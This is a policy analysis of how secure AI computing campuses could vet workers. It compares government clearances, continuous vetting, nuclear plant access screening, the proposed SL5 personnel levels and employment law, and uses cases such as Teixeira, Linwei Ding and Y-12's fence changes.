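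| 75 days, the government's goal | 62 | $9 million |

The example campus has a permanent staff of 300, so a pipeline that clears 300 people a year would suit a company that opens one fully cleared campus every year. A campus that is already running, with 15% annual turnover, would have to replace only 45 people a year and would have about 30 waiting. But some applicants give up or fail. If one in five does, the company opening a campus every year has to start 375 cases a year to clear 300 people, and up to 250 would be waiting at once.

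Clearing two hundred people is comparable to what government agencies face. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

An AI company has an advantage over many defense contractors because it has plenty of unclassified work. The technician can spend his eight months repairing the same model of server in another building on the campus, and he will be better at it when his clearance arrives. Most of the $30 million would then pay for useful work. This only works if some halls don't require a clearance, so an owner who puts the whole campus inside one secure boundary loses the best place to train new staff.

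### Ways to start sooner

The technician might begin classified work before his investigation is finished, on an interim clearance, which the contractor rule now calls temporary eligibility. Officials can grant it if they have found nothing adverse so far. It normally lasts no more than a year, and only citizens can have it. Officials can withdraw it, and he has no right to appeal.

According to Jones, a temporary Top Secret clearance covers ordinary Top Secret information, but the agency that controls the SCI in a SCIF decides separately whether to accept the clearance. If the agency refuses, the technician can't work in the third building without an escort.

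Nobody publishes how long an interim clearance takes. Employers sometimes quote the council's average times for preliminary determinations, which in early 2026 were 23 days for the group that includes Top Secret and eight days for the group that includes Secret. These determinations let people start a job but don't by themselves give a contractor's employee access to classified information. The council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can start before a final decision, but only about half of agencies had sent in data.

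Hiring someone who already has a clearance is much faster. For years, accepting another organization's clearance within the Defense Department took one day on average, and in the spring of 2026 it took two. Jones, whose site earns money when employers advertise, recommends this for urgent jobs.

Moves that involve intelligence agencies can be slower. Smith (2026) reports in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* that these agencies don't always accept each other's monitoring records, so a contractor may have to submit a new questionnaire for someone who is already cleared. Hiring from another cleared employer also leaves that employer with a vacancy, so it would help less if ten campuses were doing it than if only one were.

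### The computer system that never arrived

Much of the government's plan for faster clearances depends on a computer system called National Background Investigation Services (NBIS). In 2015 hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The theft did lasting harm to security because clearance files describe people's debts, families and past mistakes, which foreign intelligence services look for when recruiting. The Defense Department began building NBIS in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019.

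DCSA paused work on the unfinished NBIS in 2024 and now plans to modernize the old systems instead of replacing them entirely. Through fiscal year 2024, the department had spent about $1.1 billion on developing NBIS and $1.3 billion on keeping the old systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. Development should end in 2027, but Czyz testified that the schedule is still unreliable, partly because program officials haven't worked out which delays would hold up everything else. At least 46% of the milestones that depend on NBIS slipped between April 2025 and January 2026.

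Justin Overbaugh, DCSA's acting director, told the same hearing that the agency had tried to take on more missions until it "failed to achieve its core purpose altogether", according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*.

NBIS could help most with adjudication, since it should let software approve simple cases and leave the difficult ones to people. Some agencies already do this with other tools. In 2025, 34 agencies approved more than 102,000 cases automatically, and the Performance Accountability Council estimates this saved 4.2 million days, or about 41 days per case. If the technician has a clean record, software could in principle remove much of his 126-day wait for an adjudicator. The average for industry suggests this isn't yet happening for most contractors' employees.

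In June 2026, DCSA said that AI was cutting background checks "from months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Three months later, the agency's own figures still showed investigations taking 59 to 97 days on average. The claim probably applies to particular steps, such as sorting records before a person reads them.

### How continuous vetting works

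The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five or six years and those with Secret clearances every ten. A technician who ran up gambling debts a year after his investigation might keep his access for years before the next one.

Continuous vetting replaces those reviews with ongoing automated searches of criminal, terrorism, credit and public records, along with reports of suspicious financial transactions and foreign travel. An FBI service called Rap Back can report a new arrest before the next search. DCSA stopped accepting requests for the old reviews in June 2026. Contractors' employees must still update their questionnaires every five years, and must report certain events themselves, including arrests and foreign travel.

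Suppose the technician stops paying his mortgage and a credit agency records the default. An alert goes to a reviewer, who checks whether it concerns the right person, whether it is serious and whether he has already reported the default. The reviewer can close a minor alert. If the alert is serious, investigators may contact him or his employer and gather more records, and an adjudicator then decides whether he should keep his clearance. The adjudicator might accept a repayment plan or begin the process of revoking the clearance.

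ClearanceJobs reported that about 984,000 industry employees were enrolled in September 2026. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) covers the same meeting but gives 948,000, so one of the two probably swapped digits. Both put enrollment at about a quarter of everyone in the system.

For every 100 people enrolled, the checks produce about 1.13 alerts a quarter that require action and nobody had reported before. At that rate, a campus with 300 cleared staff would have about 14 a year, which its security officer could handle. The government's total is much harder to manage. Alerts that needed a review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 by mid-2025, according to Czyz.

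Most alerts turn out to be minor. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one recent quarter and rated 92% of them low risk, 6% medium and 2%, or about 10,000, high. Its reviews took 13 days on average. Its count was several times the earlier total for DCSA's service, so the agencies must count alerts differently.

### Alerts that stay open

Contractors complain that some alerts stay open indefinitely. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor ManTech, told the September meeting that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new positions or programs. The company often can't tell how long these delays will last, because DCSA hasn't promised to resolve alerts within a set time.

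DCSA replied that it is collecting more data and that some people are hard to reach because they have changed jobs or left cleared work. Contractors suggested that DCSA first call the company's security officer, who usually knows whether the person still works there and has their current phone number. That seems sensible and easy, although an investigator may sometimes have good reason not to warn the employer.

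While an alert on a technician is open, the operator of a secure hall may be unable to move him to a new classified contract where it needs him, even if he has done nothing wrong. If he is a danger, he may keep working in the hall while the case waits for an investigator. DCSA has to investigate both these cases and new applicants, so more thorough monitoring may slow hiring unless the agency gets more staff or better software.

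### What the checks detect

DCSA estimates that continuous vetting lets it learn of troubling behavior three years sooner for people in high-risk positions, including Top Secret holders, and seven years sooner for those in moderate-risk positions.

Most of that gain may come from checking more often. If trouble is equally likely to start at any time, a review every five years finds it two and a half years late on average, and a review every ten years finds it five years late. Continuous checks would remove nearly all of that delay even if they searched the same records. Reinvestigations also often ran late, which could account for the rest of DCSA's estimate.

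Hearing about an arrest within days is still useful, but the estimate covers only behavior that leaves a record the government eventually finds. An owner can't use it, or the counts of alerts, to work out how many people planning theft or sabotage pass through the checks without an alert. An unpaid loan and a secret meeting with a foreign officer are both warning signs, but only the loan is likely to appear in a database.

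### An airman on the night shift

Jack Teixeira's case shows that clearances and record checks can fail to prevent leaks. He was a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who helped keep an intelligence unit's computer network running. He received a Top Secret clearance in 2021. The next year he began sharing classified reports, many about the war in Ukraine, with friends in an online chat group. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

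The background investigation was the first chance to stop him. Local police had refused him a gun permit because of threatening remarks he made in high school, but he still got his clearance. The refusal looks like an obvious warning in hindsight, but an adjudicator at the time had to decide how far to judge an adult by what he said as a teenager, and many people with similar incidents in their past never leak anything.

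There was even less for record checks to find. The Defense Department announced in 2021 that it had enrolled its whole cleared workforce in continuous vetting, so it was presumably monitoring him. But he didn't need money and wasn't working for a foreign government. He read reports on a computer he was allowed to use, copied or photographed them, and posted them online to impress his friends, none of which would appear in a credit report or a list of foreign trips.

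People around him saw warning signs. The Air Force inspector general reported that supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence in 2022 and told him to stop. In January 2023 someone again saw him reading material that had nothing to do with his job. Some members of the unit knew about his behavior and didn't tell security officials everything they knew.

A secure data hall at 3 a.m. might look much like the night shift the inspector general described. A crew of three kept the building's heating and cooling running and answered the telephones. Crew members sometimes worked alone for hours on maintenance, and nobody controlled what they printed. Teixeira's clearance let him into the building, and his technical job gave him an account on the classified network, but no one had restricted the account to what the job required.

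The case suggests precautions the operator should take with the server technician once he is cleared, although one case can't show how often cleared people betray their employers or how many would-be leakers the investigation turns away. The technician needs to open machines and run test programs, but he seldom needs to read what is stored on them. The operator can block his account from reading the files, record everything he copies, and have a second person present when he removes a drive. It can also make sure that his supervisor knows whom to call and won't get in trouble for a false alarm.

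## Screening workers without a government clearance

Most people who work at a commercial AI campus can't get a clearance, because their employer has no classified work to give them. An electrician pulling cable there may still work within reach of model weights and cooling controls, so the owner needs another way to decide whether to trust her. Screening means an employer checks someone's history before letting them in, either by choice or because a regulator requires it. The most complete American example is the nuclear power plant, which regularly admits many temporary tradespeople at short notice without getting clearances for any of them.

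### How screening differs from a clearance

| | Ordinary employer check | Nuclear plant authorization | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The employer | The plant's owner, under federal rules | A government adjudicator |
| Criminal records | Courts and commercial databases | FBI records as well | FBI records as well |
| Intelligence records | No | The rule doesn't mention any | Yes |
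| New employer | Usually starts again | Other plants can reuse the results | Other agencies usually accept it |
| Later checks | Up to the employer | Every three or five years, plus observation at work | Continuous vetting |

A private employer generally can't send fingerprints to the FBI to check criminal records unless a law allows it. Congress passed such a law for nuclear plants, but an AI company has to search court records in the places where an applicant reports having lived, or pay a background-check company to do it.

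An employer's own check also has little legal force. Lying on the government's clearance questionnaire is a federal crime, while an applicant who lies on a private company's form usually risks only losing the job. The company can also waive its own screening policy, perhaps for a specialist it needs urgently, whereas a nuclear plant that did so would break federal rules.

### Getting into a nuclear plant

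The company that holds a nuclear plant's operating license, not the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), decides who may enter the plant, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Access Authorization*. A contractor can carry out some or all of the screening, but only the license holder can grant unescorted access.

Section 73.56 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*) requires the plant to verify the applicant's identity, take her fingerprints and review her whole criminal record and credit history. The plant must also contact employers from the past three years and ask people outside her family and household about her character. If a former employer hasn't answered after three business days, the plant records that and tries another source, so a slow reply can't delay the application for long.

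She also takes a standardized psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews her if the scores suggest a problem, or if the job is critical to safety or security. A reviewing official at the plant then weighs everything together.

The rule doesn't require workers to be citizens, but plants must check a foreign national's immigration status and look for credit records abroad. An electrician with permanent residence could therefore work unescorted near a reactor, although the stricter NIST enhancements would bar her from servicing a classified computer.

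The rule also covers anyone who can harm the plant's safety, security or emergency response electronically, including remotely. The plant must therefore screen a vendor's engineer who logs in to adjust a pump controller. An AI campus could likewise screen remote support engineers who can control its cooling and management networks.

Fitness-for-duty rules on drugs and alcohol add a test before access and random tests afterward. Plants must run at least one random test a year for every two people covered. Workers normally lose access for at least 14 days after a first violation and for five years after a second. Anyone who cheats on a test is barred permanently. These rules are mainly about safety, so an AI company might have less reason to copy them for people who never work with heavy equipment or high-voltage power.

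### Watching colleagues

Everyone with unescorted access has to watch for worrying behavior in others and report it. They pass an exam on this before they start and repeat the training about once a year. A supervisor also reviews each person annually, and interviews anyone they haven't worked with enough to form an opinion.

When someone reports a colleague, the reviewing official must reassess the colleague and suspend or end their access if there is reason to doubt them. Workers must also promptly report their own arrests and court cases, and the official evaluates each report the day it arrives. This is much faster than the handling of the open-ended alerts that defense contractors complain about, partly because the official works for the plant and is responsible for at most a few thousand people.

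Some people in Teixeira's unit noticed his behavior but didn't report everything they knew. Nuclear plants train workers to report such behavior and require them to do so, which should help, though some will still hesitate to report a friend.

Formal rechecks are less frequent than the government's continuous vetting. Nuclear plants update criminal and credit records every five years, or every three years for guards, reactor operators, network administrators and others in sensitive jobs. Between updates, they rely on reports from workers themselves and their colleagues.

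### A thousand workers for a refueling outage

A reactor shuts down every 18 to 24 months so that crews can replace fuel and do maintenance they can't do while it runs. The plant may need about 1,000 extra workers for a month or so. Many of them travel from one shutdown to the next.

Nuclear plant license holders share screening results through the Personnel Access Data System. *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, commits them to common methods so that one plant can rely on another's checks. They also use a standard personal history questionnaire, according to a short notice on NEI's *Standardizing Nuclear Access Processing and Requirements*.

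How thoroughly a plant must screen a worker depends on how long ago the worker last had access and left in good standing. The last column below shows an assumed breakdown of 1,000 outage workers.

| Time since last access | What the plant must do | Assumed workers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | Consent, personal history and identity | 500 |
| 31 to 365 days | Update the background checks; the employment part may finish up to five business days after the worker returns | 300 |
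| More than a year, less than three | Check the period since last access; new psychological assessment | 100 |
| Three years or more, or never | Everything | 100 |

With this mix, only 200 of the 1,000 workers need a psychological assessment, and half need little more than an identity check and an honestly answered questionnaire. All 1,000 must also meet the drug-testing rules. At the minimum random testing rate, there would be about 48 tests during a five-week outage.

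The industry doesn't seem to publish an average processing time, but the deadlines in the rule suggest that even a first authorization takes days or weeks. The results can be used to make a decision for only 30 days, so a process that took eight months, like a Top Secret clearance, would have to start over several times.

Under the shared system, if one plant refuses someone, no other plant may let him into its protected area, even under escort, until he has gone through the whole initial process. Other plants can also see when someone has withdrawn consent partway through. The rule lets a refused worker appeal to managers who were not involved, but he has no access while they decide, and an outage may be over by then. If a plant suspends someone only because its own paperwork is late, it can't report the suspension as a denial and must remove it from his record once he passes.

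Everyone else can be escorted, within limits. The NRC's physical protection rule requires each plant to state in its security plan how many visitors one escort may watch, both in the protected area, which is the guarded part of the site, and in vital areas, which contain the equipment most important to safety. The escort must also know what work the visitors are allowed to do there. The general SCIF rules have neither requirement.

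### Builders at a new reactor

The rule on unescorted access doesn't apply to a new nuclear plant until shortly before fuel arrives, so it doesn't cover most construction workers. Similarly, uncleared workers may build a SCIF before anything classified is inside. At its peak, the expansion of the Vogtle plant in Georgia employed more than 9,000 workers, more than at Abilene. They worked beside two running reactors, but a boundary between the construction site and the operating plant let the two follow different rules.

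Builders still face some checks. In slides from an earlier rulemaking, NRC staff proposed a full drug and alcohol program for supervisors, escorts, guards and quality inspectors, and a lighter one for other builders with regular access. This division is sensible for a large crew because a dishonest inspector can cover up for many people. If one in 20 of the example campus's 5,000 builders had such a role, the owner would screen 250 people thoroughly.

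### When screening fails

Sharif Mobley, a US citizen from New Jersey, worked as a laborer for contractors at several nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and passed the plants' checks. In 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Co-workers later recalled him talking about holy war, though apparently none had reported it to the plants. No evidence has emerged that he damaged a plant or passed on its secrets, and he may have become dangerous only after he stopped working there. But he was the kind of temporary worker the shared system admits most quickly, and the colleagues best placed to notice a change in him might have known him for only a few weeks.

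Government involvement in screening wouldn't necessarily prevent such failures. In August 2014, someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine at Doel 4, a Belgian reactor, and the turbine ran until it was badly damaged. The reactor stayed shut until December. Belgian authorities take part in vetting plant workers, yet investigators suspected an insider. They never identified the culprit. The turbine was on the non-nuclear side of the plant, and a data center's chillers and pumps may be similarly exposed if the owner concentrates on protecting the computers.

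These cases can't show how many dangerous people the screening keeps out. Plants must send drug-testing data to the NRC every year, and the agency has published summaries such as *Summary of Fitness for Duty Program Performance Reports for Calendar Year 2014*. But nobody can count the would-be saboteurs who never applied because they expected a background check. According to NEI's guide, once an insider has access, the plant must use other means to detect him or deny him the opportunity to act.

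### What AI security proposals ask of staff

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights lists bribery, extortion and placing a spy in a job among the ways a state could steal an AI model. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later work by Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national program to reach SL5 and lists personnel security among the program's key needs, along with hardware, software and facilities.

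Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard gives the most detail. It would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custody of model weights. Everyone would complete a "Private SF-86", a form modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. At the top two levels, interviewers would also speak to the applicant and to references.

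Employees at higher levels would have more obligations. Those at SenL-3 would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at SenL-4 would also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 would accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company would rescreen employees every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. If all 300 permanent staff at the example campus were at SenL-5, the company would do about 277 rescreenings a year, compared with between 60 and 100 at a nuclear plant of the same size.

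In the draft, SenL-5 replaces a government clearance, and the company's chief security officer or site security manager replaces the accrediting official. Either may report to executives who want the hall open on time. A company could reduce this conflict by hiring an outside auditor, as nuclear plants bring in independent reviewers about every two years, but no government official would have the power to refuse approval. The SL5 Task Force's own *Open Questions* asks whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

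In *Personnel Screening*, the SL5 Task Force has since described two ways of vetting people for the most sensitive access. It says a formal partnership using government investigators would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. Companies could instead use the SenL system on their own, preferably with some information from the government.

Timing complicates the partnership. The task force wants AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is less than the average wait for even a Secret clearance. A company would have to start the clearance process before making that decision, but the contractor rule forbids building up a reserve of cleared employees. The company can start private screening at any time, so it may have to rely on that for at least the first few months, even if the government eventually takes over.

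Other AI security standards cover staff in much less detail. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists sophisticated insiders as a threat, but the main gaps it identifies are technical, such as weak monitoring of the networks between accelerators. It recommends starting from NIST's SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems. Those controls include personnel screening, but each organization decides when to repeat the screening and what to look for.

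NIST's work on AI data centers has not yet covered staff. It published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft lists insider threats but leaves personnel, buildings, power and cooling to a related initiative. The draft is voluntary for private companies, though the firm thinks it may be incorporated into government contracts.

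That initiative could borrow from several competing efforts. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and the government AI center's framework for AI data center security. A company planning a campus now has to guess which, if any, will set the rules for its technicians.

### What Congress and AI companies have done

Congress has begun to ask for security standards at commercial AI sites without requiring clearances. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys, covering insider threats among other risks. The framework applies through contracts, so it would not bind a company that sells nothing to the department. No enacted defense or intelligence authorization act appears to set vetting rules for everyone who works at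 a private AI campus.

Some readers expect Congress to go further. In an article on an intelligence authorization act, ClearanceJobs predicted that cleared data scientists and engineers would be the "gatekeepers of national security-grade AI". The site serves cleared workers, and its forecast doesn't describe a duty that AI companies now have.

The companies disclose little about whom they screen or how. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage. In 2025 it reported that OpenAI was limiting which employees could know about particular projects and using fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms. Neither report gave the number of people screened or refused, and press accounts can't show how thorough the checks are.

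When Anthropic adopted stricter security for its most capable model in May 2025, it said the standard wasn't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or employees compromised by a state. SenL-5 is designed to address those threats.

Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, although Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The leaders' involvement suggests interest in stricter vetting but isn't evidence that either company has adopted the five levels.

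### What the law lets an employer ask

The owner of the example campus probably could not legally restrict most jobs to US citizens. Section 1324b of the immigration law bars employers with four or more workers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most recent permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

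The exception covers requirements but not preferences. Under the SCIF manual, citizens are preferred but other US persons are allowed, so a contractor building a secure hall may be breaking the law if it advertises for citizens only and its contract doesn't require citizenship. Export controls offer little justification for citizens-only hiring either, because they generally treat permanent residents and refugees like citizens. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal complaint that it had imposed unnecessary document checks on non-citizens in its export-control screening.

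Section 1324b doesn't protect workers on temporary visas against citizenship discrimination, but separate civil rights law protects them against discrimination based on national origin. An employer can ask everyone in a sensitive job about foreign contacts. If it asks only employees born in China, it is likely to lose in court, and it would also miss risks unrelated to national origin, such as an American employee's gambling debts. The SL5 Task Force lists equivalent screening for non-citizens as an unsolved problem because so many technical staff at AI companies aren't citizens.

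The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie-detector test. An employer investigating a specific theft may ask an employee to take one if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects them. Some security companies may also test applicants for guard jobs, and the federal government may test certain contractors' employees. An AI company therefore can't give its technicians the polygraph that some intelligence agencies require. This may not matter much, because the test would fail many innocent people.

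A computing site can use psychological tests, but less easily than a nuclear plant, where federal rules require them. Under disability law, a test designed to reveal mental illness counts as a medical examination. An employer can usually give one only after making a job offer, and only if everyone entering the same type of job takes it. Employers need a stronger reason to test current workers.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs background checks an employer buys from another company. The employer must give the applicant a separate notice and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must send her a copy and a summary of her rights so she can dispute mistakes. For jobs paying less than $75,000 a year, the background-check company must leave out most unfavorable information older than seven years, except criminal convictions.

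This law would complicate an AI industry version of the nuclear database. If several AI companies paid someone to collect and share records of rejected workers, that operator would probably count as a consumer reporting agency and have to ensure accuracy and answer disputes. The nuclear industry shares data because a federal rule requires it to. AI companies could still share records with workers' consent, but they would face more legal risk.

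State laws add further limits. The SL5 Task Force asks whether close monitoring of employees is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. In Illinois, a company needs written consent before collecting fingerprints for a door reader. Consent is easy to get from 300 permanent staff but harder to manage for thousands of contractors who change from month to month.

### Whether private checks are enough

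For an electrician who never logs in to a computer, private screening probably covers most of what matters. Debts, violence and a history of theft leave records that a company can search, and former supervisors know whether she was reliable. The company can also screen people who could never get a clearance, including non-citizens, and it can start right away. But it can't find out whether a foreign intelligence officer has been in touch with the electrician.

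The government can check an applicant's name against any intercepted messages, informants' reports or bank reports of suspicious payments it has. A private investigator won't find these by interviewing references. SL5 is meant to stop a state willing to spend up to $1 billion on an operation. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" against that threat and say companies may need help from the government.

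How much the government's records would help depends on when a person became a spy. If a foreign intelligence service trained him before he applied, the records may contain a trace of it, though a competent service would choose someone it believed the government did not know about. If the service recruited him five years after he was hired, no check at hiring could have detected it.

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, was closer to the second kind. In 2022 he began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account while developing ties to technology companies in China. At one point a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be there when he was in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

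A deeper background check on Ding in 2019 might well have found nothing wrong. Government monitoring could have flagged his travel, but Google could also have compared his badge records with his login locations. On this evidence, an AI company should improve its monitoring of copied files and unusual logins before it worries about the intelligence records it lacks. But Ding was a rather careless thief, and more skilled spies are less likely to be prosecuted, so his case may be a poor guide to catching them.

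The government could also check names without granting clearances. It already does this for port workers, including many truck drivers and construction workers. More than two million hold a Transportation Worker Identification Credential, which they get after the Transportation Security Administration checks them against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Permanent residents can apply. High-risk chemical plants could also check their workers against the terrorist watchlist until the law authorizing this expired in July 2023.

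A similar check for AI campuses would need a new law and would have to cover espionage as well as terrorism. Screening for espionage would be more difficult, because counterintelligence agencies don't like to reveal whom they suspect. If the government told a company to reject a technician who was a spy, he would learn that he had been noticed. The government might prefer to say nothing and watch him, but then the company would believe he had passed and let him into the hall. An innocent technician with the same name as a suspect might lose the job without learning why. Any such law would need an appeal process that lets him correct the mistake without showing him the secret file.

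## Reducing the area that needs cleared workers

An owner who can't find enough cleared, escorted or screened workers can reduce the number needed by enclosing fewer rooms within the secure boundary, or by enclosing them later. Clearance or escort rules apply inside this boundary from the date it takes effect. An electrician may pull cable in an empty hall on Friday without an escort but need one to fix the same cable on Monday, because the owner loaded classified data over the weekend.

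Builders can finish a hall before anything secret goes into it. They can work behind a fence that separates them from the live areas, and sometimes the owner can move an existing fence so their work falls outside it. Managers can also divide knowledge, so that each worker handles a part without learning what would make it valuable to a thief. The SCIF rules allow the first two methods, but they don't show how well either works on a large site. Nuclear weapons plants provide better evidence, because the United States has been building, running and repairing them since 1943.

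### A uranium plant on a parking lot

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons and supplies uranium for the Navy's reactors. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons plants, owns the site. The most sensitive work is done in a protected area surrounded by fences, lights, sensors and strips of open ground. Some of that work is still done in Building 9212, which dates from 1945. In 2004, NNSA began planning a replacement called the Uranium Processing Facility.

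NNSA (2011) proposed to build the plant on a parking lot "outside of, but adjacent to" the protected area. It also planned to eventually move the perimeter to enclose the finished plant. In a 2015 news report reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, an NNSA spokesman confirmed that construction would be completed outside the fence. The reporter thought it obvious that NNSA would later move the fence to enclose the plant.

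This put most of the work before the date the boundary took effect. Consolidated Nuclear Security's *The Nation's Uranium Processing Facility* (2018), a fact sheet from the contractor that runs Y-12, gives a peak workforce of more than 2,000. If 2,000 uncleared people had worked one shift inside the protected area, with one escort for every three people, they would have needed about 670 escorts.

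NNSA doesn't seem to publish how many of the builders held clearances anyway. The builders still had to follow some site rules while working outside the fence. The Y-12 National Security Complex's current terms for contractors, *Y-12 Access to Site* (2026), require everyone who works on the premises to be a US citizen unless the contract provides otherwise. That is stricter than the minimum for building a SCIF, so the electrician with permanent residence would need an exception to work anywhere on the premises, including the parking lot.

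NNSA also changed the design. The 2011 plan put all the uranium work in a single building of 388,000 square feet. In an amended decision, NNSA (2020) split it into several buildings. Consolidated Nuclear Security explains that each building has to meet only the safety and security requirements of its own function, which should make construction and equipment installation cheaper. Transformers and air compressors, for example, don't need the same walls as enriched uranium. Chillers at a computing site can likewise be housed behind different walls from the data hall's.

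The project is nevertheless over budget and behind schedule. According to GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), the estimated cost rose from $6.5 billion in 2018 to $10.35 billion, and the expected start of full operations slipped from 2026 to 2034. Reviews by NNSA and the Energy Department did not list clearances among the four root causes, which were poor contractor performance, the pandemic, labor availability and procurement costs, and late warnings about overruns.

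This is only weak evidence that building outside the fence avoided a clearance problem. The reviewers were explaining what went wrong, so they had no reason to list delays that never happened. But they found that the contractor had to pay unplanned hiring and retention incentives because so few workers were available. Together with higher procurement costs, these incentives had added more than $330 million by July 2022, about 9% of the eventual increase. Some of the missing workers may have been cleared. Most of the increase had other causes, though, and an owner who moves a project outside the boundary will still have to compete for electricians.

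Splitting up the buildings didn't guarantee that they would be finished on time either. The contractor finished the site preparation and basic infrastructure on time and under budget. But the mechanical and electrical building, which is much closer to what a data center needs, was due in 2020 and wasn't finished until July 2022.

### Moving the fence

Y-12 later used the opposite approach for its demolition workers. The Energy Department wanted to tear down large, contaminated, unused buildings inside the protected area. The DOE Office of Environmental Management's *Major Protected Area Project to Reduce Oak Ridge Costs, Accelerate Cleanup* (2021) explained that as long as the buildings stayed behind the fence, all the cleanup workers would need top security clearances, and their trucks and equipment would have to pass through the high-security gates. So NNSA moved the fence to put the buildings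 outside it.

| | 2011 plan | At groundbreaking, April 2021 | Result, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the protected area | 90% | About 50% | Nearly 50%, or almost 70 acres |
| Cost | Not separate from the new plant | $160 million | $260 million |
| Completion | After the new plant opened | 2025 | February 24, 2026 |

The cost in the middle column comes from ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Reducing Top-Security Footprint Around Y-12* (2021), and most of the last column comes from the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Major construction concludes on West End Protected Area Reduction Project at Y-12*.

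The plan to remove 90% of the area depended on moving all the enriched-uranium work into the new plant and a storage building beside it. In 2012 NNSA dropped the laboratory, assembly and machining work from the new plant to control its cost. That work stayed in the old buildings, which probably explains why the fenced area couldn't shrink as much. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 13* (2014) reported that NNSA postponed the fence project in March 2014. It took another 12 years to open the area to uncleared workers.

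NNSA's *The West End Protected Area Reduction Project is Complete* (2026) projects savings of $300 million to $500 million, mainly because demolition workers will no longer need special clearances. NNSA doesn't explain whether this figure already subtracts the $260 million it spent. If it doesn't, the net saving is $40 million to $240 million.

According to the local cleanup office's announcement, its manager, Jay Mullis, expected the change to cut cleanup costs by "more than 40 percent". The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Major project begins at Y-12 to shrink high-security footprint* (2021), published the same month, reports that he expected to save "as much as 40%". Both figures are forecasts that will take some years of demolition to test, and neither separates the cost of clearances from the cost of getting trucks through the gates.

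Still, even the forecasts imply that working inside a high-security fence is very expensive. A job that costs 40% less outside the fence costs about 67% more inside. An AI campus wouldn't face the same penalty, since it has no nuclear weapons material to guard or mercury-contaminated buildings to demolish, but a developer who fences in more land than necessary would still pay extra for every later repair and extension.

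Shrinking the boundary after construction is also expensive. Y-12 spent about $3.7 million for each acre it removed and took nearly five years to build the new perimeter. The cost included a new entry building and repairs to parts of the old perimeter, and the sensors around a data center would surely be simpler. But an owner can draw a small boundary before construction for little more than the cost of a careful site plan.

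### When the work has to happen inside

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico couldn't use either approach. NNSA wants the lab's plutonium building, PF-4, to make at least 30 weapon cores a year, so construction crews have to replace equipment while other people work with plutonium in the same building. The crews need clearances or escorts because the rooms they are refitting are inside the plant and can't be fenced off from the rest of it.

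The laboratory has scheduled much of the construction at night, which keeps the builders out of the operators' way. Night work doesn't remove the need for clearances, because the plutonium and the classified equipment stay in the building. Scheduling can remove that need only if the classified material arrives after the workers leave or is removed before they start.

An AI campus will probably face the Los Alamos problem a few years after it opens. Accelerators go out of date quickly, and replacing them may also mean replacing the power cables and cooling pipes at the racks. If the owner does this one row at a time in a live hall, every installer needs a clearance or an escort. Emptying one building at a time, wiping or removing its drives, and handing it back to an uncleared crew would be easier. On a campus with eight buildings, that takes an eighth of the campus out of service during each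 refit. The owner would have to inspect the hall again before loading any data, and if an agency had accredited the hall, its accrediting official would have to agree to the plan.

The National Security Agency's data center near Bluffdale, Utah, is much more like an AI campus than any plutonium plant is. It opened around 2014 with about 100,000 square feet of computer halls in a complex of roughly a million square feet. Power equipment, cooling, offices and other support space took up the other 90%. A boundary around the computer halls alone would have left most of the building work outside.

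It is unclear whether the agency took advantage of this. In 2012 the journalist James Bamford wrote in *Wired* that contractors with Top Secret clearances were building the center. He could have meant that the companies held facility clearances, which don't give their electricians personal clearances. The agency doesn't seem to have published the share of workers who held clearances, so the Utah center is better evidence about floor space than about labor.

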